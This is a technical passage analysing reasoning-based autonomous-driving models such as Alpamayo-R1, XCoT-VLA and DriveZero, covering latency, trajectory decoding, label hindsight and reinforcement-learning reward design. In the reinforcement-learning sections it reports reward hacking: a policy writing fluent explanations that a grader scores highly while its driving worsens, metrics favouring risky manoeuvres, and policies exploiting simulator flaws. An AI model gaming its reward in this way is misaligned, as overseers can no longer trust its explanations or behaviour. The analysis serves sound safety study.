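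In lane changes, XCoT-VLA reduced the sideways error after six seconds from 1.62 metres to 0.65. A version that reasoned in ordinary sentences reduced it to 0.77, so most of the improvement came with either form of reasoning. The size of the gain is uncertain because a further experiment, on what the paper calls a separate set of lane changes, has exactly the same baseline figures but a smaller improvement. In that experiment, combining the tokens with extra navigation data reduced the error only to 1.11 metres.

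| How reasoning connects to the path | Example | What an inspector can read | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text comes first, and the decoder has access to it | Alpamayo-R1 | A sentence giving the decision and its cause | 70 ms for 40 tokens, out of 99 ms in total |
| A slow language model advises a fast planner | DriveVLM, dual version | Advice about a slightly earlier scene | The planner doesn't wait, but the advice is as old as the slow model's running time |
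| The planner receives a vector | ORION | A scene description that reaches the planner only through the vector | One run of the language model, plus any text it writes first |
| Reasoning stays in hidden states | Latent-CoT-Drive | Candidate paths, without the predictions that go with them | About 120 tokens by default, against an average of 72 for text |
| A few coded intentions come first | XCoT-VLA | Two to six labels, with no object named | 39 to 66 ms for the reasoning alone |

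The times come from different models and chips. Alpamayo-R1 ran on a workstation card and XCoT-VLA on a data-centre card, neither of which is a car's computer. XPENG's comparison also favours its own design because it sets six tokens against a long, 80-token rationale, which takes 279 to 307 milliseconds. A 40-token rationale would take 149 to 177 milliseconds by the same formula, still well over the 83 milliseconds available to a system that replans 12 times a second. Tan and colleagues describe hidden reasoning as faster than text, but their default setting generates more tokens than the average text trace. The time saving appears in shallower versions, which plan less accurately.

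Alpamayo-R1's pipeline takes 29 milliseconds without reasoning and 99 milliseconds with it, so writing the reasoning trace more than triples the delay. On the wet road, where the system had 0.24 seconds to react, 99 milliseconds would use about 40% of that time. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) finds that the trajectory decoder becomes the main bottleneck once developers cut the released model down to a single reasoning pass.

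### From camera images to controls in Alpamayo-R1

*Alpamayo-R1* takes as input the last two seconds of images from two forward cameras, one with a 120-degree view and one with a 30-degree telephoto view. An encoder divides each image into patches and turns them into tokens that the language model can process alongside words. In the paper's example, an image of 448 by 280 pixels becomes 160 tokens, each covering 28 by 28 pixels.

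This choice limits what the policy can reason about, because no later stage can recover a pedestrian whom the tokens failed to capture. At that resolution and a distance of 15 metres, one token from the telephoto camera covers about half a metre of street, and one from the wide camera covers two to three metres. If 30 centimetres of a pedestrian are visible beside the van, that part is only three or four pixels wide in the wide image.

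Larger images and more cameras would help, but they add tokens, which take time to process. With six to ten cameras, this encoder would produce thousands of tokens for each moment. The paper tests two alternatives, one of which compresses the images up to 20-fold without raising the average path error. That average covers a broad mix of driving, so it's a poor guide to whether the compression preserves the details needed to detect small or half-hidden people.

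The car's recent motion and any navigation instruction also become tokens. All the tokens go into Cosmos-Reason, a vision-language model that NVIDIA had trained on 3.7 million questions and answers about physical scenes. NVIDIA then added 100,000 driving samples labelled with the objects that mattered and the reasoning behind the next action. On LingoQA, a set of questions about driving scenes, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 66.2, compared with 62.2 for a general model of the same size. The extra training improved its answers about traffic, but that doesn't necessarily mean it drives better.

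The language model then writes the trace, and the decoder (NVIDIA's "action expert") produces the path. During training, the language model also learns to write the path as 128 tokens, so that words and movements share one sequence and reinforcement learning can adjust both. The car doesn't use these tokens, because generating them one by one would take 222 milliseconds, while the decoder takes 9. According to NVIDIA, the newer Alpamayo 2 Super also pairs a 32-billion-parameter reasoner with a 2-billion-parameter decoder, and it accepts input from up to seven cameras.

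The decoder turns noise into a path by a method called flow matching. In training, the method takes the recorded driver's controls a, some random noise ε and a number t between 0 and 1, and mixes them:

a_t = t·a + (1 − t)·ε

At t = 0 this is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the recorded driving. The straight line between them has the constant direction a − ε. The decoder receives the mixture, the value of t and the language model's stored results, and learns to output that direction. On the road there is no recording, so the decoder starts from fresh noise and takes small steps of size δ in the direction v that it estimates:

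a_(t+δ) = a_t + δ·v

Suppose the controls were a single number, the recorded driver braked at −4 m/s², and the noise was +1. The direction from the noise to the recorded value is then −5. Five steps of size 0.2 each change the value by −1, taking it from +1 to −4. The real decoder does this for 128 numbers at once and re-estimates the direction at every step. It takes ten steps by default, but NVIDIA used five for its timing figures.

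Starting from noise is useful because a scene often has more than one good path. A driver could stop behind a van that blocks the lane or pull out around it. A network trained to output one path with the smallest average error might plan a path between these two and hit the van's rear corner. With flow matching, some noise samples lead to stopping and others to overtaking. This makes testing harder, because the same policy can produce different paths in the same scene, and passing one run doesn't show that the other likely paths are safe.

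NVIDIA also prevents the decoder's training errors from altering the language model. Developers want some separation between reasoning and control because teaching a policy to explain itself can make it drive worse. When XPENG trained the reasoning tokens and the driving through the same weights, the forward error over the first two seconds rose from 0.28 metres to 1.17. Giving each its own weights brought the error back to 0.28.

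### Why the output is acceleration and curvature

For each of the 64 time steps, the decoder outputs an acceleration a and a curvature κ, which is 1 divided by the turning radius. Ordinary software then calculates the positions, using the equations of a unicycle, an idealised vehicle that rolls only in the direction it is pointing. With speed v, heading θ and a time step Δt of 0.1 seconds:

v_next = v + a·Δt

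θ_next = θ + κ·v·Δt + ½·κ·a·Δt²

x_next = x + ½·Δt·(v·cos θ + v_next·cos θ_next)

The equation for y is the same, with sines in place of cosines. At 40 km/h, or 11.1 m/s, braking at 8 m/s² reduces the speed to 10.3 m/s after one step, and the car moves 1.07 metres. If the decoder holds the deceleration at 8 m/s², the car stops after about 1.4 seconds and 7.7 metres, which is the dry-road stopping distance from the hazard analysis.

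A network that outputs positions directly can put one point 20 centimetres to the side of its neighbours. Since the points are a tenth of a second apart, the car would have to move sideways at 2 m/s and then back. If the network outputs acceleration and curvature instead, an error can't cause such a jump, because it only changes the speed or the bend slightly and the later points continue from there. The heading also changes only while the car is moving, so the decoder can't plan a turn on the spot. NVIDIA first trained on positions and found that sensor noise in the recordings disturbed the learning. It now fits smoothed controls to each recorded path and trains on those.

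With this representation and flow matching, 97% of trajectories stayed within a comfortable range of acceleration, compared with 44% for a baseline that output its path as six compressed tokens. The average error fell from 0.681 metres to 0.644. NVIDIA changed the decoder and the representation together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

"Feasible" has a narrow meaning here, because the unicycle equations don't account for tyre grip or keep the path away from pedestrians. On the wet road from the hazard analysis, where the car can brake at only 5 m/s², the decoder could still plan to brake at 8 m/s². The planned path would be smooth, but the car would stop 4.6 metres beyond its end.

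### Where the reasons come from

Recordings of driving show what the driver did but not why, so NVIDIA needed the reasons added afterwards to train the reasoning. Earlier datasets had done this loosely, giving advice such as "be cautious", background facts such as sunny weather, and causes that only became visible after the driver had acted. NVIDIA built the Chain of Causation dataset, with 700,000 labelled video segments, to avoid these faults.

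Each label starts with one decision about speed, one about steering, or one of each, chosen from a fixed list. The list has seven speed decisions, such as yielding or following the vehicle ahead, and eight steering decisions, such as changing lanes or moving over within the lane. The causes come from an open-ended list of things that affected the decision, including road users, traffic lights, lane markings and the planned route. The labeller then joins the decision and its causes into a sentence.

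The timing rules are meant to keep later events out of the explanation. For most manoeuvres that respond to something, the labelled moment (the keyframe) is half a second before the car starts to brake or steer. Only things visible in the two seconds before the keyframe count as causes. If the driver beside the van brakes at 10.0 seconds, the keyframe is at 9.5 and the causes must be visible between 7.5 and 9.5. A pedestrian who came into view at 9.2 can be a cause, but if the pedestrian came into view at 9.7, the annotator has to mark the cause as unobserved. For slower decisions, such as waiting for a gap before changing lanes, annotators use a range of moments.

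Human annotators first list possible causes from the two seconds of history. They then use the next six seconds to identify the decision, and write the sentence using causes from their list. They also discard clips of illegal or unsafe driving. A second annotator checks every label, and experienced auditors review 10 to 20% of them again. The checkers reject circular reasoning and prefer the immediate cause. For example, when a car stops third in a queue at a red light, the preferred cause is the car in front.

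People produced or verified about a tenth of the labels, and large models such as GPT-5 wrote the rest. To create the machine-written labels, software first detects changes in the car's motion, such as the start of braking, and uses them as keyframes. The labeling model then receives video at two frames a second, along with the car's path and speed, and writes the decision, causes and sentence.

### Hindsight in the labels

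The labelling model receives the two seconds before the keyframe and the six seconds after it. It needs the later six seconds to identify what the driver decided, but only an instruction in the prompt directs it to take the causes from the earlier two. If a pedestrian walks out just after the keyframe and the car brakes, the model may write "yield to the pedestrian" for a moment when nobody was visible. A policy trained on enough such labels learns to mention pedestrians its cameras haven't picked up.

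A subtler form of this mistake satisfies the timing rule. The labeller could write that the driver slowed because the van blocked the view, and the van was visible in time. But the labeller may have chosen the van only because someone later stepped out from behind it. Human annotators can make this mistake too, though listing the causes first makes it less likely. No labeller asked the drivers why they braked, so even a careful label is only a plausible explanation.

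Hindsight can affect XCoT-VLA's labels more directly. XPENG's software extracts the driver's behaviour from three seconds before the moment being labelled to six seconds after it. Several vision-language models then generate reasons that fit the behaviour, and the software keeps the one they agree on most. This filters out odd mistakes made by a single model, but it can't remove errors caused by hindsight, because all the models receive information about what the driver did next.

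To check its labels, NVIDIA had GPT-5 grade 2,000 samples using true-or-false questions about the decision, the causes and the link between them. GPT-5's grades matched human grades 92% of the time. This figure measures agreement between graders, not the accuracy of the labels. If humans had approved 92% of the labels, a grader that approved everything would match them just as often. The paper also lists GPT-5 as one of the models that write the labels, so it may overlook the kinds of errors it tends to make.

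By this grading, structured labels scored 132.8% higher on cause and effect than free-form ones. If the scale ends at 100%, the free-form labels scored at most 43%, but the paper doesn't give the structured labels' absolute score. For Alpamayo 2 Super, an AI-generated summary on NVIDIA's page reports a similarity of 0.652 between machine and expert labels on 8,000 clips. The number is hard to interpret because the summary doesn't explain how similarity was measured, but the labels could still often disagree about causes.

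### What the reasoning added

NVIDIA tested the labels by training three versions of a 0.5-billion-parameter model on the same clips. One learned only trajectories, one also learned to name its upcoming movements (such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left"), and one learned full reasoning traces. The table shows the average distance in metres between each model's path and the recorded driver's path over six seconds, when the model was given the route.

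| What the model learned | Ordinary scenes | Hard scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory only | 0.834 | 0.994 |
| Named movements and trajectory | 0.821 | 0.928 |
| Reasoning trace and trajectory | 0.794 | 0.868 |

The reasoning model's error was nearly 13% lower in hard scenes, the source of the paper's "12%" claim, and about 5% lower in ordinary ones. That fits the argument that reasoning matters most when a scene is unusual. But about half of the gain in hard scenes came from naming the movements, which involves no causal reasoning. The rest of that gain is a better estimate of what causal reasoning added, but the table has no error bars to show how much it might vary between training runs.

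Route information reduced error more than reasoning did. In ordinary scenes, before any training on the labelled clips, a model with route information had an error of 0.848 metres and one without it had an error of 0.996 metres. Without the route, reasoning improved the small model by less than 2% over trajectory-only training, but improved a 3-billion-parameter model by 7%. Some errors that look like poor judgement may be wrong predictions of where the driver wanted to go.

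The error measure also understates how far off a car would be. Each model proposes six paths and the measure counts only the one closest to the recording, but a car has to follow one path without knowing which is closest. On the Chain of Causation data, the most likely path from the supervised 0.5-billion-parameter model was 2.12 metres off on average. The reasoning model also did better in NVIDIA's simulator tests, though these covered only 75 scenes.

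### The limits of supervised training

*Alpamayo-R1* gives four reasons why training on labelled examples isn't enough. The first is noise in the labels. If the labelling model tends to name the vehicle ahead as the reason for a driving decision whenever there is one, the policy learns that habit along with the good explanations. The second is weak generalisation. A policy can memorise that braking near a crossing usually goes with the words "yield to pedestrians", and then fail to write a useful explanation when a delivery robot crosses.

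The policy can also cite causes that aren't in the scene. Supervised training rewards the model for predicting the next word of the label, without checking the words against the image. It barely penalizes a wrong "pedestrian" in a long, otherwise correct sentence. For the same reason, the model can omit things that matter. In one example from the paper, the car approaches construction barriers while the reasoning trace describes smooth traffic and no obstacles.

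Finally, the reasoning trace can contradict the planned path. In one example from the paper, the trace for a car at a stop sign correctly describes slowing, stopping and driving on, but the planned path stops halfway and never resumes. In a rule-based check of the supervised model, the trace and the path agreed in only 62% of cases, though the check also counted any trace it couldn't interpret as a failure. One likely contributor is that the model is always given the correct earlier words during training, but on the road it has to continue from its own, including any mistakes.

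Contradictions are the easiest of these faults to detect automatically. Software can check whether the model wrote "yield" but planned a path at constant speed, without knowing if there was anyone to yield to. NVIDIA used this check as one of the rewards in the reinforcement learning that followed.

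## Reinforcement learning and the choice of reward

Supervised training leaves a driving policy with good and bad behaviors, and reinforcement learning changes how often each one appears. The algorithm updates the network using scores from the reward, so the reward determines what the policy gets better at. Most of the safety problems therefore start with the reward.

### Comparing rollouts in a group

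Alpamayo-R1 and several similar models are trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO samples several rollouts from the policy in the same scene and compares each rollout's reward with the group's average. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older algorithm, trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the expected reward in each situation. GRPO has no critic, which saves a lot of memory.

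Suppose the policy makes four rollouts beside the parked van. One brakes smoothly for the pedestrian and scores 0.9, two brake late and score 0.5 each, and one barely slows and scores 0.1. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *CritiqueDriveVLM*, give the common form of GRPO, which calculates an "advantage" A for each rollout from its reward r:

A_i = (r_i − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.28, so the advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training makes the smooth braking more likely and the fourth rollout less likely. It also limits the size of each step, so that one high score can't change the policy drastically in a single update. With a limit of 20%, for example, making the best rollout more likely brings no further gain once its probability is 1.2 times what it was when the policy produced it.

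*Alpamayo-R1* uses a weighted form. It subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, then converts the advantages into weights:

A_i = r_i − mean of r

w_i = exp(β·A_i) / Σ_j exp(β·A_j)

Training then increases the weighted sum of log π(τ_i) − λ·KL, where π(τ_i) is the probability that the policy gives to rollout i and λ sets the strength of the KL penalty, explained below. β controls how sharply the weights favour the best rollouts. The four advantages are 0.4, 0, 0 and −0.4. With β = 5, the exponentials are 7.39, 1, 1 and 0.14, so the weights are about 0.78, 0.105, 0.105 and 0.014. Even the worst rollout has a small positive weight, but it still becomes less likely because the probabilities of all possible rollouts add up to one and the best rollout gains most.

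The two forms handle small differences in reward differently. If the rewards were 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.49, dividing by the standard deviation would again give advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The common form would therefore treat a difference of one hundredth the same as the difference between braking and not braking. The weighted form would give nearly equal weights, from 0.26 down to 0.24. This matters when a language model assigns the reward, because its grades can easily vary by more than a hundredth for no good reason.

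Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from those of the supervised model. NVIDIA penalises this divergence to stop the policy from over-optimising a noisy or biased reward. Without the penalty, the policy could move any distance from the supervised model to exploit a flaw in the reward. But the penalty also makes the supervised model's mistakes harder to correct. If that model rarely mentions half-hidden pedestrians, the penalty makes it harder for the new policy to learn to mention them.

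Tan and colleagues got their best results without the KL penalty. Their reward was based only on closeness to the recorded driver's path, which already keeps a policy near human driving. A reward based on a grader's opinion does not do this, so their result is a poor reason to drop the penalty in systems that use other rewards.

### The three rewards in Alpamayo-R1

A separate language model, such as DeepSeek-R1 or Cosmos-Reason, grades the reasoning. It compares the policy's trace with the dataset's trace for the same scene and awards 0 to 5 points. A trace gets 5 if both the behaviour and the causes match the dataset's, 3 if the behaviour is roughly right but the reasoning is incomplete or slightly wrong, and 0 if it is unrelated or opposite. In the van example, "slow for the pedestrian entering the lane" might earn a 5 and "slow for the parked van" a 3. NVIDIA justifies using such a grader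 by arguing that language models can check driving explanations well even when they can't write good ones.

The grader receives camera images from only the last moment of the two-second history, and these can't show whether a pedestrian was walking or standing still. A more serious problem is that the scale measures agreement with the label. If the label was made with hindsight and includes a pedestrian who wasn't yet visible, the policy gets a better grade for mentioning that pedestrian too.

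To compute the consistency reward, software converts the planned path into simple movements such as "gentle decelerate", extracts the intended manoeuvre from the trace and compares the two. The rollout gets 1 if both speed and steering match and 0 otherwise, including when the software can't interpret the trace. A trace that reads "keep speed, the road is clear" followed by a path at constant speed gets 1 even if the car hits a pedestrian. The consistency reward therefore has to be combined with other rewards, and it doesn't test whether the stated reason influenced the path.

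For the trajectory itself, the paper gives this formula:

r_traj = λ_L2·‖x_pred − x_expert‖² + λ_coll·[collision] + λ_jerk·J

The first term is the squared distance between the planned path and the human driver's path. The bracket is 1 if the planned path hits something and 0 otherwise, and J measures jerk, meaning abrupt changes in acceleration. All three quantities grow as the path gets worse, so training would reward collisions unless the coefficients are negative or the training code subtracts the total.

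The three terms can also conflict. Emergency braking can prevent a collision, but it is jerky. If the human driver steered past the pedestrian and the policy stops instead, the policy may end up 20 metres behind the recorded car, which makes the squared distance 400. The collision coefficient has to be large enough to outweigh this distance penalty, or the policy scores better by staying close to the recorded trajectory and clipping the pedestrian.

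Reinforcement learning adjusts the path tokens, but the car follows paths from the separate decoder, so engineers need to check that those paths improve when the tokens do.

Because each update needs many rollouts and grades, NVIDIA doesn't run this stage on all its data. It favours scenes in which the policy's preferences disagree with the rewards. In the van example, the rewards imply probabilities of 0.78, 0.105, 0.105 and 0.014. If the policy gave most of its probability to the rollout that barely slows, the scene would be a strong candidate. NVIDIA adds a similar share of random scenes to keep the data varied. However, a wrong label can cause the same disagreement as a wrong policy, so this method could concentrate training on labelling errors.

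### What the reported gains measure

NVIDIA tested the rewards on its 0.5-billion-parameter model. The figures describe the most likely of six rollouts in each scene.

| Training | Path error | Reasoning grade | Consistency | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Reasoning reward added | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Reasoning and consistency rewards | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
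| All three rewards | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

The paper's main claims are a 45% gain in graded reasoning (3.1 to 4.5) and a 37% gain in consistency (0.62 to 0.85). Both come from the version without the trajectory reward, which still had close encounters in 6.2% of cases. Adding the trajectory reward cut that rate to 3.7% and reduced the gains to 42% in reasoning and 34% in consistency. These smaller gains are more relevant because developers would deploy the version with fewer close encounters.

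The grades in the table come from the same kind of critic that supplied the reward, so the rise from 3.1 to 4.5 shows that the policy learned to write traces that this critic scores highly. The grade alone doesn't show whether the traces describe causes more accurately or are just worded more like the labels.

In the second row, which used only the reasoning reward, the grade rose to 4.5, as high as in any version, but the path error grew and the consistency fell to 0.53. NVIDIA interprets this as the policy producing fluent explanations that didn't carry over into its driving. This is one of the clearest published examples of a driving policy exploiting its reward, though the harm was limited, since close encounters also fell slightly.

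The consistency score has a similar weakness, because the rule used to measure consistency also sets the reward in training. Some of the gain may come from sentences that are easier for the software to parse.

The path error in the third row is better evidence, because it fell by 9.4% even though neither reward in that version measured distance from the human path. A plausible explanation is that the grader rewards the policy for stating the driver's decision and the consistency check rewards it for doing what it states, so together they push it towards doing what the driver did. However, the table gives no error bars, and the result comes from one small model.

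A more convincing test of the reasoning would use a grader that wasn't involved in training, or people who don't know which model wrote each trace. Smaller models also need an independent evaluator. Hugging Face's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* suggests using Alpamayo 2 Super both to train models for the car and to evaluate them. If it did both, it would score smaller models highly for mistakes they had learned from it.

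### A benchmark score as the reward

Instead of designing a reward, a developer can use the score from a public test. *NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a popular one, the PDM score, named after a rule-based planner called the Predictive Driver Model. NAVSIM gives the policy real sensor data once, holds its planned path fixed for four seconds, and assumes that other road users don't respond to it. The score for each scene is

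PDM score = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

NC (no at-fault collision) is 0 if the car hits a road user and 0.5 if it hits a static object. DAC (drivable area compliance) is 0 if the car leaves the road. EP (ego progress) compares the car's progress with the most the rule-based planner could achieve without a collision. TTC (time to collision) is 0 if the car would come too close to hitting another vehicle at its current speed and heading. C (comfort) depends on whether acceleration and jerk stay within limits.

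A car that stays stopped makes no progress but gets full marks for gap and comfort, so it scores (0 + 5 + 2)/12, or 7/12. A car that makes full progress with an unsafe gap also scores 7/12, from (5 + 0 + 2)/12, so in such a scene the score can't distinguish a useless policy from a dangerous one.

The comfort term can make the reward favour the more dangerous manoeuvre. Suppose the parked van pulls out while the car approaches at 40 km/h, and the rule-based planner finds a way to squeeze past and cover 44 metres in four seconds. A policy that brakes hard and stops after 10 metres gets 0.23 for progress, 1 for keeping a safe gap and 0 for comfort, for an overall score of 0.51. A policy that squeezes past with an unsafe gap but no collision gets 0.58. Under this formula, squeezing past scores higher whenever hard braking would leave the car with less than 40% of the possible progress.

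Some of NAVSIM's exceptions also work better in a test than in a reward. It ignores certain collisions in which the policy's car is stationary, and it discards low progress scores when the possible progress is under 5 metres. Both are reasonable, since a car waiting at a red light shouldn't lose points. But a policy that trains on millions of such scores has a strong incentive to stop when in doubt, even where a real driver behind would run into it. The gap component is also all-or-nothing, so the policy gains nothing from leaving more room than the threshold requires.

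The paper calls its weights robust because the top three entries in a 2024 competition kept their places when the weights were made equal. This shows that the ranking of finished systems was stable, but a policy trained to maximise the score could still behave differently under different weights.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026), a comparison of driving benchmarks, describes an extended version of the score that adds penalties, such as for ignoring traffic lights, but waives the penalty for any rule that the human driver also broke in that scene. This exemption makes sense if crossing the centre line was the only way round a van blocking the lane. As part of a reward, it would also teach the policy that it may break a rule wherever the recorded driver broke it through carelessness.

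AutoVLA and ReCogDrive, two language-based policies with a reinforcement stage, have PDM scores of 89.1 and 90.8 out of 100 in a comparison by *DriveZero* (2026), a report from the carmaker Xiaomi. Both also learned from human trajectories, so the scores don't reveal how much reinforcement learning added. DriveZero's own camera-only planner, in its version with extra simulated training scenes, scores 95.3, while the human drivers score 94.8. The components explain how it got ahead:

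| Component | Human drivers | DriveZero with extra scenes |
|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision | 100 | 99.2 |
| Stays on the drivable area | 100 | 99.4 |
| Safe time to collision | 100 | 97.3 |
| Comfort | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Progress | 87.5 | 92.5 |

The planner did worse than the human driver on all three safety components and better on progress. NAVSIM's test set has about 12,000 samples, so a collision score of 99.2 corresponds to at least 96 failures. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the planner, because NAVSIM excludes most human mistakes by removing scenes in which the human driver scored below 80. Even so, few people would call this driving better than a human's. The planner also picks its final path with a network trained to predict the components of the PDM score, so the evaluation metric was again used in training.

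### Making a reward harder to exploit

One remedy is to stop good behaviour in one respect from making up for danger in another. The report on *DriveZero* does this for DriveRL, the policy that later acts as the camera planner's teacher. Its reward at each step t is

r_t = h_t + (1 − d_t)·(g_t + (1/110)·q_1·q_2·…·q_6)

Here h_t is a penalty for serious events, d_t is 1 when such an event ends the rollout, and g_t is a bonus for reaching the goal. The six q values are scores from 0 to 1 for safety, compliance and comfort. Because the formula multiplies them, a zero for any one reduces the driving-quality reward for that step to zero, whereas an unsafe gap removes only 5/12 of the PDM score. The drawback is that while one value is stuck at zero, improvements in the other five do not increase the reward.

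DriveRL can also use its reward while driving. It tries up to 64 possible next actions in a short simulation and estimates the return from each with the critic from its training. The critic is more likely to overrate at least one action when there are more candidates, so DriveRL departs from its usual action only if an alternative scores better by a fixed margin. The search raised its average score in closed-loop simulation from 93.01 to 93.57.

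Another approach is to train a model as the judge. Liu and colleagues first trained a baseline with rewards only for the right format and the right answer. It still produced many wrong outputs with invented objects or contradictions, which they used as examples of bad reasoning to train a verifier. The verifier scores perception, logic and safety at 0, 0.5 or 1 each, and Liu and colleagues added these scores to the reward. It also writes criticism, after which the policy tries again but loses points for needing a second attempt. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about driving rose from 55.5% to 76.5%, but the policy didn't drive. Because the verifier learned from an earlier model's mistakes and stays fixed while the policy changes, it may miss new kinds of mistakes that appear as the policy adapts to it.

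The established alternative in language models is to learn the reward from human preferences. People choose the better of two outputs, and a reward model learns to give the chosen one a higher score. For driving, they could compare two paths past the van and express preferences that are hard to write as a formula, such as how much room feels considerate. *Alpamayo-R1* describes this approach but uses a language model as the judge because it can supply far more grades. People can also miss rare failures, since a path that would fail once in 10,000 attempts looks just like a safe one in a short video.

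Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *OmniDrive-R1*, tried to reward a model for basing its reasoning on the image. Their model can zoom in on part of a camera view and label it. A separate network called CLIP, which measures how well an image matches a piece of text, then compares the cropped image with the label. This needs no human annotation, but it creates an obvious loophole, because the model could collect more reward by zooming again and again. Zhang and colleagues therefore shrink the reward for each further zoom:

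R_p = sim_1 + λ·sim_2 + λ²·sim_3 + …

If every match scored 0.3 and λ were 0.5, five zooms would earn 0.58 instead of 1.5. The formula weakens the incentive to add zooms but doesn't remove it, because each one still earns something. Zhang and colleagues also cap the number of zooms at five and give a bonus for zooming only when the final answer is right. The matching reward also doesn't measure relevance. A clear crop of a bus labelled "bus" scores well even if the important object is the half-hidden pedestrian.

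OmniDrive-R1 uses the matching reward only in its first training stage, on general image questions. The second stage uses driving questions and rewards only correct answers and the right format. Overall, answer accuracy rose from 37.8% to 73.6%. As with CritiqueDriveVLM, this measures answers to questions, so it doesn't show that the reward would make a car brake earlier.

### Recorded scenes and simulators

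The least resource-intensive way to score a rollout is to compare it with a recording. Alpamayo-R1's trajectory reward works largely this way, and its reasoning reward compares the reasoning trace with the recording's label. Its consistency reward compares the trace with the policy's own path, so it needs no recording. Tan and colleagues also score rollouts against recordings, using the negative of the average distance from the recorded path as the reward. The policy therefore never encounters the consequences of its own plan, although they call their method closed-loop reinforcement learning.

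For training in which actions have consequences, NVIDIA offers AlpaGym, which connects a policy to the AlpaSim simulator. AlpaSim rebuilds recorded drives as three-dimensional scenes and renders new camera images when the car leaves the recorded path. AlpaGym runs the policy in these scenes, calculates rewards from what happens and updates the policy, by default with GRPO. It currently supports the 10-billion-parameter Alpamayo 1.5. NVIDIA's guide suggests a simple first reward:

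reward = progress − 10·(collision) − 5·(off-road) − 0.01·(distance from the recorded path)

With a finite collision penalty, enough extra progress can outweigh the risk of a crash. If progress runs from 0 to 1 and a collision subtracts 10, a manoeuvre that gains an extra 0.2 raises the expected reward as long as it adds less than a 2% risk of collision, because 0.02 × 10 = 0.2. One collision in 50 such manoeuvres would be unacceptable on a real street. NVIDIA presents the formula as a starting point and advises adding terms for the failures that appear in simulation. Its guide reports no driving results, so it doesn't show how much safer AlpaGym makes a policy.

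*AXE* (2026), a technical report on an entry to NVIDIA's AlpaSim driving challenge, describes a model trained first on recorded driving and then with PPO in AlpaSim. Colliding or leaving the road brings a penalty and ends the attempt immediately. Because rendering takes a lot of compute, the policy acts only twice a second during PPO training, although the simulation runs at ten steps a second. At 40 km/h, a car travels 5.6 metres between decisions. This limits safety training, because on the wet road in the hazard analysis the system had only 0.24 seconds to react. Practice at this rate can teach a policy to slow down before it reaches the van, but can hardly teach it to respond faster once the pedestrian appears.

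A learned world model can replace the reconstructed scene. *X-World 1.6* (2026) uses one to generate the next camera images after each of the policy's actions. Such a model could produce streets and events that nobody recorded. There is little evidence so far that this improves driving, since the report includes only qualitative impressions from the developer's own road testers.

### Learning to drive without human trajectories

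DriveZero departs furthest from imitation, and it uses no language reasoning. Xiaomi's team avoided the heavy computation of rendering images by splitting the work between a teacher and a student. The teacher, DriveRL, receives a map and the positions of up to 96 road users instead of camera images. It has only 5.7 million parameters, which start at random values. The simulator ran 196,608 scenes at once on 96 GPUs, and training took about 21 hours. Training consisted of 2,400 updates, each with 22 seconds of driving per scene, for a total of as much as 2.9 million hours of simulated driving. This is about 36 times the recorded hours used for the first Alpamayo models.

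For each recorded frame, the teacher receives the positions of everything in the scene and drives on for 20 steps. The student, a camera-only planner, learns to output the same path from the images. The teacher can also generate paths to other destinations, such as a left turn where the human driver went straight, so one recording provides several training examples.

With these extra destinations, a student trained on the teacher's paths did better than one trained on human paths. This is good evidence that human trajectories aren't essential for learning to plan. Human driving still influences the training, however, because the scenes come from recorded drives and the teacher's training goals are points that the human driver later reached.

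The student also brings back some of the problems of imitation. It never drives in a simulator during training, so it doesn't practise recovering from its own errors. It may also copy decisions that depend on information it doesn't receive. If the position data include a pedestrian whom the student's cameras can't pick up, the teacher brakes and the student learns to brake for no visible reason.

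### Why rare crashes teach so little

A policy that drives fairly well rarely crashes, even in simulation. Suppose it crashes once in 1,000 attempts at a scene, and GRPO compares eight rollouts at a time. The chance that all eight avoid a crash is 0.999^8, or 99.2%. In those groups the policy learns only about progress and comfort, although the purpose of the training is to prevent the crash. It learns nothing from a group in which all eight rewards are equal.

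Crashes at realistic rates provide almost no training signal. A 20-second scene at 40 km/h covers 222 metres, so a policy that crashes once in 100,000 kilometres would crash in about one of every 450,000 such scenes. Only about one in 56,000 groups of eight would include a crash.

A larger crash penalty doesn't solve this, because it has no effect on groups without a crash. In the common form of GRPO, it may not help in groups with a crash either. If seven rollouts have the same reward and the eighth crashes, dividing by the standard deviation gives the crash an advantage of −2.65, whether the penalty is 10 or 1,000. Similarly, in the weighted form, once the crash's weight is close to zero, a larger penalty can't reduce it much further.

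Developers therefore reward something more frequent than crashes, such as keeping a safe gap, or they select scenes in which crashes are likely. The first approach depends on choosing a good substitute, and the PDM score shows how that can go wrong. The second makes danger more common in training than on real roads. If a pedestrian steps out from behind half the parked vans in training, the policy may learn to brake for every parked van, which drivers behind it won't expect.

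In *DriveZero*, adding 237,000 simulated scenes from outside the normal range of driving raised the student's score by 8.3 points on disturbed scenes, where the simulation had moved the car away from its recorded position. But the student's score fell by 1.8 points on the original versions of those scenes.

Even when a crash does occur, the decision that caused it may have come many steps earlier in the rollout. A car that acts ten times a second makes 200 decisions in a 20-second scene, and if it hits someone at the end, the mistake may have been not slowing down three seconds earlier. Acting twice a second reduces the number of decisions to 40, which is the other reason *AXE* uses the lower rate.

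### How policies learn a simulator's flaws

A policy trained in a simulator adapts to whatever happens there, including things that would never happen on a road. In the AlpaSim tests for *Alpamayo-R1*, other road users followed their recorded movements regardless of what the policy did. Suppose the recorded driver passed a parked van at a steady speed with another car close behind. If the policy brakes, the replayed car behind keeps going and hits it. With a reward that subtracts 10 for any collision, the policy would learn that braking near parked vans is dangerous. NVIDIA also reports a test score that excludes rear-end encounters. A training reward needs a similar exclusion, but it would then not penalize the policy for causing rear-end collisions by braking sharply for no reason, and the policy could do the same in real traffic.

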